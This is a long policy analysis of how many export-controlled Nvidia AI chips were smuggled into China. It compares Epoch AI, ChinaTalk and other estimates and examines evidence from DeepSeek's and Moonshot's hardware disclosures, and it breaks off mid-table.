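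They expected little large-scale smuggling before Nvidia's next generation of chips, because China could still import A800s and H800s, but the United States restricted both later that month. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. By the middle of that year, he wrote, eight smuggling networks had each given journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, these deals would total at least 16,000 chips.

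Grunewald and Aird also lowered their forecast because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks from a distance. Their scenarios proved much more accurate than their quantities. Grunewald and Fist based their estimate for 2024 on the same two methods, and Company-1 in the Supermicro case bought in bulk much as the cloud fronts in Grunewald and Aird's scenarios did. A model can therefore be fairly accurate about how smuggling works and still be wrong about its size by a factor of 50.

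### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI had far more evidence to work with in April 2026. For each case on its list, it first estimated how much of the hardware reached China. It assumed that at least half of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then applied a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80% and a 90% interval of 61 to 94%. Finally, it divided by the detection rate, for which it chose a median of about 25%:

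total smuggled = compute in known cases that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate.

Suppose all 282,000 documented H100e count as having reached China. The 20% discount leaves about 226,000. If investigators have found 80% of all smuggling, the total is 282,000, because the discount and the allowance for undetected cases cancel out. If they have found 25%, the total is about 900,000, and if they have found 10%, it is almost 2.3 million.

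Epoch AI's median of 530,000 is much lower than 900,000 because Epoch AI discounts the doubtful cases further. The right-hand column of the table includes three-quarters of the Supermicro entry and half of the Megaspeed entry, the midpoints of the assumed ranges. That reduces the compute in known cases from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e before the 20% discount.

| Detection rate | Total if every documented chip arrived (H100e) | Total with the two largest cases at their midpoints (H100e) |
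|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | about 900,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | about 2.3 million | about 1.5 million |

The midpoints give 612,000 at a detection rate of 25%, which is still above 530,000. Discounts on the smaller cases and the shapes of the distributions the simulation draws from probably explain some of the remaining difference.

Moving down either column changes the total eightfold, while how the two largest cases are treated changes it by about a third. Better evidence about how much smuggling goes undetected would therefore improve the estimate more than better evidence about Megaspeed.

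Detection rates may also differ between large and small schemes, so applying a single rate to both can be misleading. With the discounts above, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases contribute about 129,000 H100e and all the others about 24,000. If investigators find 80% of the compute in very large schemes but only 10% in smaller ones, the total is about 400,000 H100e. If those rates are reversed, the total is 1.3 million. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more employees, warehouses and invoices, so it is probably harder to hide, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure. But its organizers can afford better disguises, such as warehouses full of dummy servers.

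### A detection rate from other crimes

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud. It says about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected, but does not name the studies. It considers these crimes more similar to chip diversion than drug smuggling is, because diversion also involves false paperwork and financial deception.

The comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud is reasonable but loose. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out how much their ordinary checks miss, but nobody has inspected a random sample of AI chip buyers. A company that commits fraud usually has auditors and shareholders in the same country as the regulator, while a chip buyer in Malaysia may be a shell company that closes after one order. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had a single export control officer for all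 of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit BIS investigations inside China. These are reasons to expect a lower detection rate for chip smuggling than for tax evasion.

There are also reasons to expect a higher detection rate. Almost all the chips come from one company and carry serial numbers, and a few large server makers handle many of them. Journalists have also taken far more interest in AI chips than in ordinary tax returns.

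The calculation also requires the share of smuggled compute that investigators detect, rather than the share of schemes. The two can differ, just as investigators who uncover a third of corporate frauds may have uncovered more or less than a third of the money.

Epoch AI's main text gives the rate a 90% interval of 10 to 80% and a median of 25%, but a footnote gives an interval of 10 to 60% and a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the simulation, because 24.5% is the geometric midpoint of 10 and 60% (the square root of their product). A modeller would normally set the median of such a distribution this way, and for 10 and 80% the midpoint would be 28%. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate. In the right-hand column of the table, the total is 255,000 H100e at a rate of 60% and 191,000 at 80%.

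Trade statistics give a rough estimate of the detection rate based on the chips themselves. Juniewicz's mirror gap between Malaysia and China is $3.2 billion for 2024 and 2025. Singapore prosecutors have charged three people over $390 million of servers shipped to Malaysia, and the EarthMade case involves about $300 million more. If all those servers went on from Malaysia to China in those two years, and the gap is entirely smuggling, investigators have found about 22% of the smuggling. Adding half of Megaspeed's missing chips raises the share to 48%, and adding all of them raises it to 75%.

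These percentages are probably too high for smuggling as a whole. Some of the EarthMade shipments were in 2023 or went through Singapore, and the gap omits servers that both sides declared as something else. Malaysia has also attracted more scrutiny than most other routes. Still, the calculation suggests that 25% is plausible and that where Megaspeed's chips ended up affects both the detection rate and the documented total.

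### The resale side

Epoch AI's second calculation starts with vendors in China and does not depend on an estimate of what share of diversion cases is detected. Epoch reasons that every smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer, so counting departures and counting sales should give about the same total.

The researchers extended Grunewald and Fist's vendor model to 2025. They widened the range for the number of vendors that year to 20 to 200, because reporters had published fewer counts. They also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 restriction created a rush for other chips.

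Epoch AI also changed how its simulation handles differences between vendors, so that all vendors share good and bad years but each also varies individually. Applying one randomly drawn sales figure to every vendor would make the range of totals unrealistically wide, because a single high draw would make the whole market enormous. If each vendor had a separate draw, the high and low draws would mostly cancel out and the range would be too narrow.

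Epoch AI assumed that 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors and brokers, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%, and scaled up its estimate to include buyers who arrange their own imports. Its final median of 700,000 H100e therefore corresponds to roughly 574,000 sold through vendors and brokers.

One reason for choosing such a high share is that all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. This is weak evidence, because middlemen advertise, talk to reporters and quarrel with partners. A technology company that quietly used its own foreign subsidiary would be much less likely to appear among the known cases. It would also be absent from the vendor counts, so both calculations could miss the same chips.

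### Why the blend is higher than the average

Epoch AI combined the two sides by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

| Calculation | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Blend | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

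The blend has a median of 660,000, which is higher than the simple average of the two medians (615,000), even though it gives extra weight to diversion, which has the lower median. The blend's median is higher because it averages draws from lopsided distributions.

Suppose, for example, that each side has three equally likely totals: 300,000, 600,000 and 1.2 million. The median on each side is 600,000. Averaging one draw from each side gives nine equally likely pairs, whose averages in order are 300,000, 450,000, 450,000, 600,000, 750,000, 750,000, 900,000, 900,000 and 1.2 million. Their median is 750,000, because a high draw pulls the average up by more than a low draw pulls it down. The range also becomes narrower in practice. Both draws have to be 1.2 million for the average to be that high, so the chance of that total falls from one in three to one in nine. The same is true of 300,000.

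The published figures fit this explanation. If both sides are roughly lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), giving diversion 60% of the weight produces a median of about 660,000 and an interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million.

Averaging makes sense if the two sides' errors are unrelated, because an overestimate on one side will then often offset an underestimate on the other. It makes less sense if one method may simply be wrong, or if both miss the same chips. An alternative is to pick one side at random in each draw, with the same 60% weight on diversion, and use its total unchanged. This would change the median little, to about 590,000 H100e, but would give a much wider interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

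The choice affects how confident anyone should be about the minimum. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its 90% interval starts at 290,000. The blended model therefore leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that the total is below 300,000. Using the diversion side alone, that chance is about 20%.

The timing of smuggling within each year is even less certain. Epoch AI divided its annual estimate for 2024 into quarters in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier. The quarterly estimates almost double between the first and last quarters because H100 production was rising, not because anyone observed more smuggling.

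### Three estimates with shared evidence

Two other groups have published comparable totals. Grunewald and Fist estimated the total for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used their 2024 figure and added a simulation for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count all of China's computing power. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

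| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 140,000, from Grunewald and Fist | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | not covered | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | not covered | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
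| H100e, 2025 | not covered | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The 378,000 chips are Epoch AI's own attempt to combine the 2024 and 2025 figures from the other two groups.

ChinaTalk's H100e figure for 2024 is too high if the model it came from is right. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, although about a third of them were A100s. Using the model's median of 103,000 H100e would lower ChinaTalk's two-year total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

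ChinaTalk also got its two-year interval by adding the low ends of the two yearly intervals together, and likewise the high ends. This is correct only if a high total in one year always goes with a high total in the other. If the yearly estimates can be off in different directions, the two-year interval should be narrower and the median somewhat higher.

Epoch AI's total for 2025 is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's. More than half of that difference is because Epoch counts about 30% more chips. The rest is because Epoch includes a higher share of Blackwells, so its chips average 1.7 H100e each, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk. To support that higher share, Epoch cites the Supermicro indictment, the Megaspeed imports and the *Financial Times* report that B200s were widely available.

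The three estimates are close given how wide their intervals are, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and its 2024 range for the number of vendors from them. Both later estimates rely on the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report. Epoch also thanks Grunewald, Fist and the ChinaTalk article's author for their feedback. If the original range for sales per vendor was five times too high, at least part of that error would carry over into all three estimates.

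The three estimates agree mostly because they start from the same reports and make similar assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The Malaysian mirror gap is a better check because none of them used it. The gap is about 107,000 chips for a single route, which is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand, but it cannot show whether 450,000 H100e is closer to the truth than 660,000.

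### Could overlapping lists reveal the missing cases?

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They can catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 80. If 20 of those have marks, about a quarter of the fish in the lake must be marked, so the lake holds about 400. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

total = number on list 1 × number on list 2 ÷ number on both lists.

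Researchers could estimate the total by comparing the smuggling schemes that prosecutors know about with those that journalists found independently. If journalists had found half of the prosecutors' schemes, they would probably have found about half of all schemes. None of the three estimates uses this method, although it could in principle replace the detection rate borrowed from other crimes.

Epoch AI's cases are enough for a trial run. Six appear to come from prosecutors: Supermicro, Hao Global, Ho and Li, ALX, Aperia and Li Ming. (The Aperia and Li Ming entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to the $390 million in the Singapore case.) Seven come from journalists: Megaspeed, the five sellers and carriers, and the vendor Gate of the Era.

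No scheme is definitely on both lists, so the simple formula would divide by zero. A standard correction adds one to the length of each list and to the number of matches, then subtracts one from the result. With no matches, it gives (7 × 8 ÷ 1) − 1 = 55 schemes. But Gate of the Era may have sold servers from the alleged Supermicro scheme. If it did, there is one match and the estimate falls to 27. A second match would reduce it to about 18.

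If 13 of 55 schemes are known, the detection rate would be 24%, almost the same as Epoch AI's median. The agreement is a coincidence, because the lists are far too short for this method to give a stable answer. If one scheme appeared on both lists, the rate would rise to 44%.

Longer lists would reduce that problem but leave several biases. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a scheme neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. But reporters follow up indictments, and investigators read the news. For example, Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed and the US investigation of the company have each drawn on the other. Both groups are also more likely to notice large schemes. All of this creates extra matches between the lists, which make the estimated total too low.

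Other biases make the estimate too high, because it rises each time researchers fail to match two records of the same scheme. Prosecutors mostly look at sellers outside China, while reporters often interview vendors inside it, so the two groups can see opposite ends of the same scheme without realizing it. Sources with names like "William" and "Mike" are also hard to match to defendants.

A count of schemes would not give a count of chips either. The smallest entry on Epoch AI's list is six A100s and the largest is about 80,000 chips, so another 40 schemes could add almost nothing or several times the known total. C4ADS's shipment records could serve as a third list to help researchers measure how much the other two depend on each other. But the average shipment in those records is about the size of one server, and researchers would need the names of the companies involved to match a shipment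 to a case.

Counting individual chips would work better. If someone recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips in Chinese data centers and found that 250 belonged to servers in known cases, the detection rate would be about 25% of chips, and the estimate wouldn't rely on a comparison to tax evasion. Repair shops in China could provide a sample because they handle hundreds of Nvidia chips a month, though their customers' chips are older than average and some entered the country legally. Allen quotes a report that smugglers duplicated the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, so researchers would need to read the numbers electronically instead of from labels and match them with Nvidia's sales records.

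### New cases since April 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its total since April 2026, although several large allegations have emerged. Adding them to the case list and rerunning the model could be misleading.

A new case doesn't necessarily raise the estimated total. The EarthMade indictment concerns roughly 8,500 chips that allegedly left for China in 2023 and 2024. If they were all H100s, applying the usual 20% discount and 25% detection rate would add 27,000 H100e to the total. But Epoch AI had already allowed for undetected smuggling in 2024. If that allowance covered these chips, the total should stay the same and the detection rate should rise.

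The choice matters much more for the roughly 240,000 chips that, according to The Information, Alice Huang's network helped move. If they are worth 240,000 H100e, all reached China in 2024 and 2025, and none are on the existing list, the documented total would rise from 282,000 to 522,000 H100e. With a 20% discount and an unchanged detection rate of 25%, the estimate would be about 1.7 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. If the true total is still about 660,000, investigators and journalists would instead have found about 63% of it.

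A large smuggling discovery should probably raise the estimated total somewhat, because such a discovery would be surprising if little smuggling remained hidden. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its simulation, and its median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Physical evidence for the 240,000 chips is still limited. The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). At eight chips each, that is about 3,200 chips, or 1.3% of the alleged total. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) describes $270 million of hardware in China, enough for about 8,700 chips at $31,000 each, or 3.6% of the total. The two reports may cover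 some of the same servers.

These findings make it much more likely that the network got chips into China, but they do not establish that it moved close to 240,000. A revised model should use a range for the allegation, as Epoch AI did for Megaspeed's missing chips. The range should start near the few thousand chips that reporters have traced and extend to the full 240,000.

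## What do DeepSeek and other developers' disclosures tell us?

Some AI developers publish partial information about the chips they use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip China could import lawfully until October 2023. The figures are plausible, but they cover a single training run. A month later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, 24 times as many. By their breakdown, China could have lawfully imported all but about 10,000 of those chips.

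### What DeepSeek reported about V3

A full training disclosure gives the model's size, the amount of training text, the type and number of chips, and how long they ran. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all four. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses 37 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

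Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant, took 5,000. Spread over 2,048 chips, the total comes to 57 days.

DeepSeek calculated the often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million by multiplying its reported chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, so the cost is not separate evidence of how many chip-hours it used.

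### Do the figures fit together?

Researchers can check the chip-hours against the size of the model and the amount of text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3, that gives

operations = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

An H800 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, as many as an H100. At that speed, DeepSeek's chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. DeepSeek therefore needed about 35% of their peak capacity, or 33% if the later training stages are included. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a third of the peak is ordinary.

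In a follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reported measuring its use of the 16-bit peak at 39 or 44%, depending on how some operations are counted. Both are higher than 35%, probably because the six-operation rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The paper also gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the figure in the first report.

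This kind of check can expose an implausibly low figure, but it can't rule out extra computing that a developer left out. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. If it had claimed half a million chip-hours, its chips would have had to run at 92% of even their 8-bit peak, far above what real training runs achieve. But if the true figure were 5.3 million, twice what DeepSeek reported for pre-training, the chips would have run at about 17% of their 16-bit peak, which is inefficient but possible.

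Other laboratories can test some of the figures. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone can count the parameters. It also released its code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between chips. A laboratory with enough H800s could measure whether each one processes about 1,540 tokens per second, the rate DeepSeek's figures imply. The number of training tokens is harder to verify because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

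The House Select Committee on China (2026) found the same 2.788 million chip-hours in records it obtained from Nvidia, whose engineers worked with DeepSeek, according to a letter from its chairman to the Commerce Secretary. Nvidia's staff probably copied the figure from DeepSeek's report rather than confirming it independently, because the sentence the letter quotes from Nvidia's records matches one in the report word for word.

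### Does V3's design fit the H800?

DeepSeek had a good reason to say it used the H800 even if it had used something else. The H100 has never been legally available in China, so admitting to using it there would have meant admitting to a breach of US export controls. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines V3's design for evidence of whether DeepSeek lied.

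To make the H800, Nvidia slowed the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's engineers worked around this by avoiding tensor parallelism, which splits one calculation across several chips and requires them to exchange results constantly. They also scheduled the work so chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, and sent each token to sub-networks on no more than four servers. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that these choices suit chips with slow connections. It concludes that DeepSeek has many H800s and that a model like V3 can be trained on them alone.

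Limiting each token to four servers reduces traffic between servers, which would also help on H100s, because Nvidia slowed only the links inside each server on the H800. Avoiding tensor parallelism is better evidence of H800s, since DeepSeek did so specifically because of the slower links. The design is strong evidence that DeepSeek developed V3 with H800s in mind, but software written for H800s also runs on H100s, so the design does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company. CSIS notes reports in the Chinese press that DeepSeek used H100s to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

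### What the training figure leaves out

DeepSeek states that its chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments. Its table includes 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, about 0.2% of the total, although CSIS writes that post-training is excluded.

The experiments behind V3 were substantial. Before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training each on roughly a trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit versions. Patel and colleagues report that V3's method for reducing the memory needed to process long texts took several months to develop. Failed runs of V3 itself probably add little, because DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier version during training.

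A large research programme can run on relatively few chips if it has enough time. If DeepSeek spent five chip-hours on experiments for every one in the final run, the total would be 16.7 million chip-hours, which the same 2,048 chips could deliver in 340 days. The missing experiments are therefore consistent with DeepSeek having 50,000 chips or only a few thousand.

Developers need chips to serve users while they are also using chips for research. DeepSeek runs V3 and R1 on H800s, each of which generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). At that rate, a service producing 500 billion tokens a day would need about 3,100 chips to generate them, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. It would need additional chips to process users' prompts. DeepSeek's stock of chips must therefore have grown once its app became popular,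 unless it moved chips from research or rented some.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 covers several Hopper models. CSIS gives the firm's breakdown, which also includes 10,000 A100s from the previous generation. The table converts the chips to H100e, counting each of the slower H20s as about 0.15.

| Chip | Estimated number | H100e | Could China import it lawfully? |
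|---|---:|---:|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | about 3,200 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | about 4,500 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| **Total** | **60,000** | **about 27,700** | |

The H100s make up a sixth of the chips but 36% of the computing capacity. They are the only chips on the list that must have been smuggled if they are in China. Patel and colleagues say only that DeepSeek has "access to" them, and that its chips are in more than one place. DeepSeek could be renting some of the H100s abroad, or an overseas subsidiary could have bought some before the October 2023 rule covered Chinese companies everywhere. But Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, which makes large-scale renting less likely.

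The rest of the list is easy to explain without smuggling. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 H800s would have cost $300 million, a small part of Nvidia's sales to China, which by CSIS's count exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023. Nvidia made more than a million H20s in nine months of 2024 and early 2025, so DeepSeek's estimated share was about 3%.

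SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, according to CSIS, so outsiders cannot check its estimate the way they can check V3's chip-hours. It estimates that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, or $27,000 per chip, which is reasonable for this mix of chips. SemiAnalysis is more confident that DeepSeek invested over $500 million in chips, which would buy about 19,000 at the same average price. High-Flyer put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, according to House committee findings reported by CyberScoop, but the two companies share their chips, so High-Flyer may have paid for many of them itself.

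DeepSeek's follow-up paper is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 H800s. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but wrote that they deployed just over 2,000 because of policy and regulatory constraints. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer had another 8,000 H800s, they must have used them for something else, such as trading or serving users, or kept them elsewhere. Otherwise, the estimate is too high.

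#### One estimate, repeated

Several other figures for DeepSeek's chips come from SemiAnalysis. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, suggests that he misunderstood a figure for all Hopper models. That mistake would roughly double DeepSeek's estimated computing capacity, because SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers equal only about 24,500 H100s.

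In April 2025, the House committee reported that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. This number also came from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), so it should not count as a second estimate. The committee also asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia responded that it follows the government's directions "to the letter".

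The House Select Committee on China strengthened its wording within nine days. The press release for its report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), cites press reports that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, including models that the United States restricts. By then the restricted models included the H800, so that description also fits chips bought lawfully in 2023. The committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), then stated as fact that DeepSeek had acquired chips through shell companies and third-party vendors. The claim is believable because shell companies are a known smuggling method, but testing it would require the companies' names, invoices or chip serial numbers.

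### Evidence in the models themselves

By 2026, the dispute had shifted to Blackwell chips, which China has never been able to import without a licence. US officials and journalists, including The Information in December 2025, alleged that DeepSeek was using them. None of them published technical evidence, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis that looked for such evidence in the models.

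Before training begins, software fills a model with random starting values. Those values can depend on the type of chip that generates them, and training does not erase every trace. Unemployment Labs recovered traces from published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwells, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hoppers. Unemployment Labs confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

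This is stronger evidence than an unnamed source's claim, because other researchers can repeat the analysis on the same published weights. The analysis identifies only the chips that generated the weights' starting values. A developer could in principle generate those values on Blackwells and then train on other chips, but it is hard to see why four companies would do so.

However, a Blackwell in Malaysia leaves the same trace as one in Shanghai. The match therefore cannot show whether a company used smuggled chips or remote access, or how many chips it used. Officials also feared that Chinese companies had obtained Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). If those chips stayed abroad, they were not smuggled into China either.

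### The Moonshot filings

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, faces more specific allegations. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. He did not say how many chips it had acquired or how many it had used remotely. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

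Financing documents that Bloomberg obtained in November do give a quantity. They describe an August 2026 deal in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. Grunewald reports that Lingmeixin bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. The documents do not explain where the subsidiary got them.

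Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Supermicro said it did no business with them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US export licence, but the United States reviews licence applications for B300s with a presumption of denial.

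The documents are better evidence that the servers exist than that Moonshot rented them. Lingmeixin used the servers as security for a 200 million yuan loan, and a bank has good reason to check that its collateral is real. The loan is 6.25 million yuan per server, somewhat less than the 8 million yuan or more that such servers cost in China that June, so its size is believable. But Lingmeixin also pledged the Moonshot contract as security. A borrower might exaggerate or invent a deal with a famous customer to get a loan, and a bank would find the deal harder to check than the servers. The records may have been changed either to correct them or to hide the deal.

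Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a month before the reported contract, so it cannot have trained K3 on servers it first rented under that deal. The documents make it more plausible that Moonshot uses banned chips in China, but they do not directly support the White House's claim about K3.

The number of chips is also small. At eight per server, there would be 256. If each is worth about 2.5 H100s, as a B200 is, together they equal about 640 H100s, and DeepSeek's V3 training run would have taken about six months on them. A company with one of China's strongest models must have had much more computing capacity than this.

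Some of that capacity was probably abroad. Hess reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026) that Moonshot was looking in early November to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, which US law did not then restrict. It later abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia after the United States announced a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That deal was worth more than twice as much as the Qingyang one, so even a model trained entirely on Blackwells could have used few or no smuggled chips.

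### Why disclosures favour lawful chips

A developer can publish its chip-hours if it trained on lawful H800s, but it risks sanctions if it discloses using smuggled B300s. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that by June 2026 a US government panel had approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Developers may also want to hide Nvidia chips from their own government. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, says Moonshot circumvented Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

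The runs that developers describe in detail are therefore probably not typical, and a survey of only published hardware details would overstate the share of chips obtained lawfully. But a developer's failure to disclose its hardware is, by itself, only weak evidence that it used smuggled chips. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gave no figure for computing power, and Patel and colleagues infer that DeepSeek was hiding the size of its stock of chips. DeepSeek may equally have wanted to keep its methods from competitors.

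Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips, according to Patel and colleagues. Such claims would help it recruit researchers. In the V3 report, it had a reason to understate instead, because a low number made its engineering look more impressive.

### From one run to a national total

If DeepSeek's account of V3 is true, the company had at least 2,048 H800s for about two months in 2024. The account doesn't show that any were smuggled, because DeepSeek could have bought all of them lawfully. Even if all of them had been smuggled, they would amount to 0.3% of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's central estimate.

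Adding up disclosures from several developers would raise the minimum chip count for China as a whole, but only if the runs took place at the same time. A company that trains one model in spring and another in autumn may use the same chips for both. Chip-hours alone are even less informative, since 2.788 million chip-hours could come from 2,048 chips in 57 days or 10,000 chips in 12 days. Researchers would also have to leave out any chips that developers rented abroad.

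Estimates of a company's holdings are more useful for judging the scale of smuggling, but less certain. If DeepSeek's supposed 10,000 H100s all entered China illegally in 2024, they would make up about 6% of Epoch AI's central estimate for that year. That share is believable for one leading developer, but so are about 12% and 3%, which it would be if the national total were half or twice as large.

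Moonshot may soon have to disclose more, because it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Investors will want to know where its computing power comes from and whether it could lose that access. Misleading them would carry its own legal risks, so a prospectus could be more informative than a technical report, even if it describes the chips only in general terms.

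## What share of China's AI compute came through offshore routes?

Smuggled and rented chips together probably provide about half of the AI computing capacity available to Chinese companies, though the share could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds. Smuggled chips alone make up about 16% of the total in ChinaTalk's estimate and about a third in Epoch AI's. Most of that difference comes from what each group includes in the total, and some comes from disagreement about smuggling.

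### From 16% to a third

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use, from all sources, up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawfully imported foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
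| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **100%** |

Epoch AI leaves out rented chips because it counts only hardware that has physically entered China. Three changes to ChinaTalk's count reproduce Epoch's result.

| ChinaTalk's count, changed step by step | Smuggled H100e | Total H100e | Smuggled share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
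| As published | 452,000 | 2.84 million | 16% |
| Without rented chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 25% |
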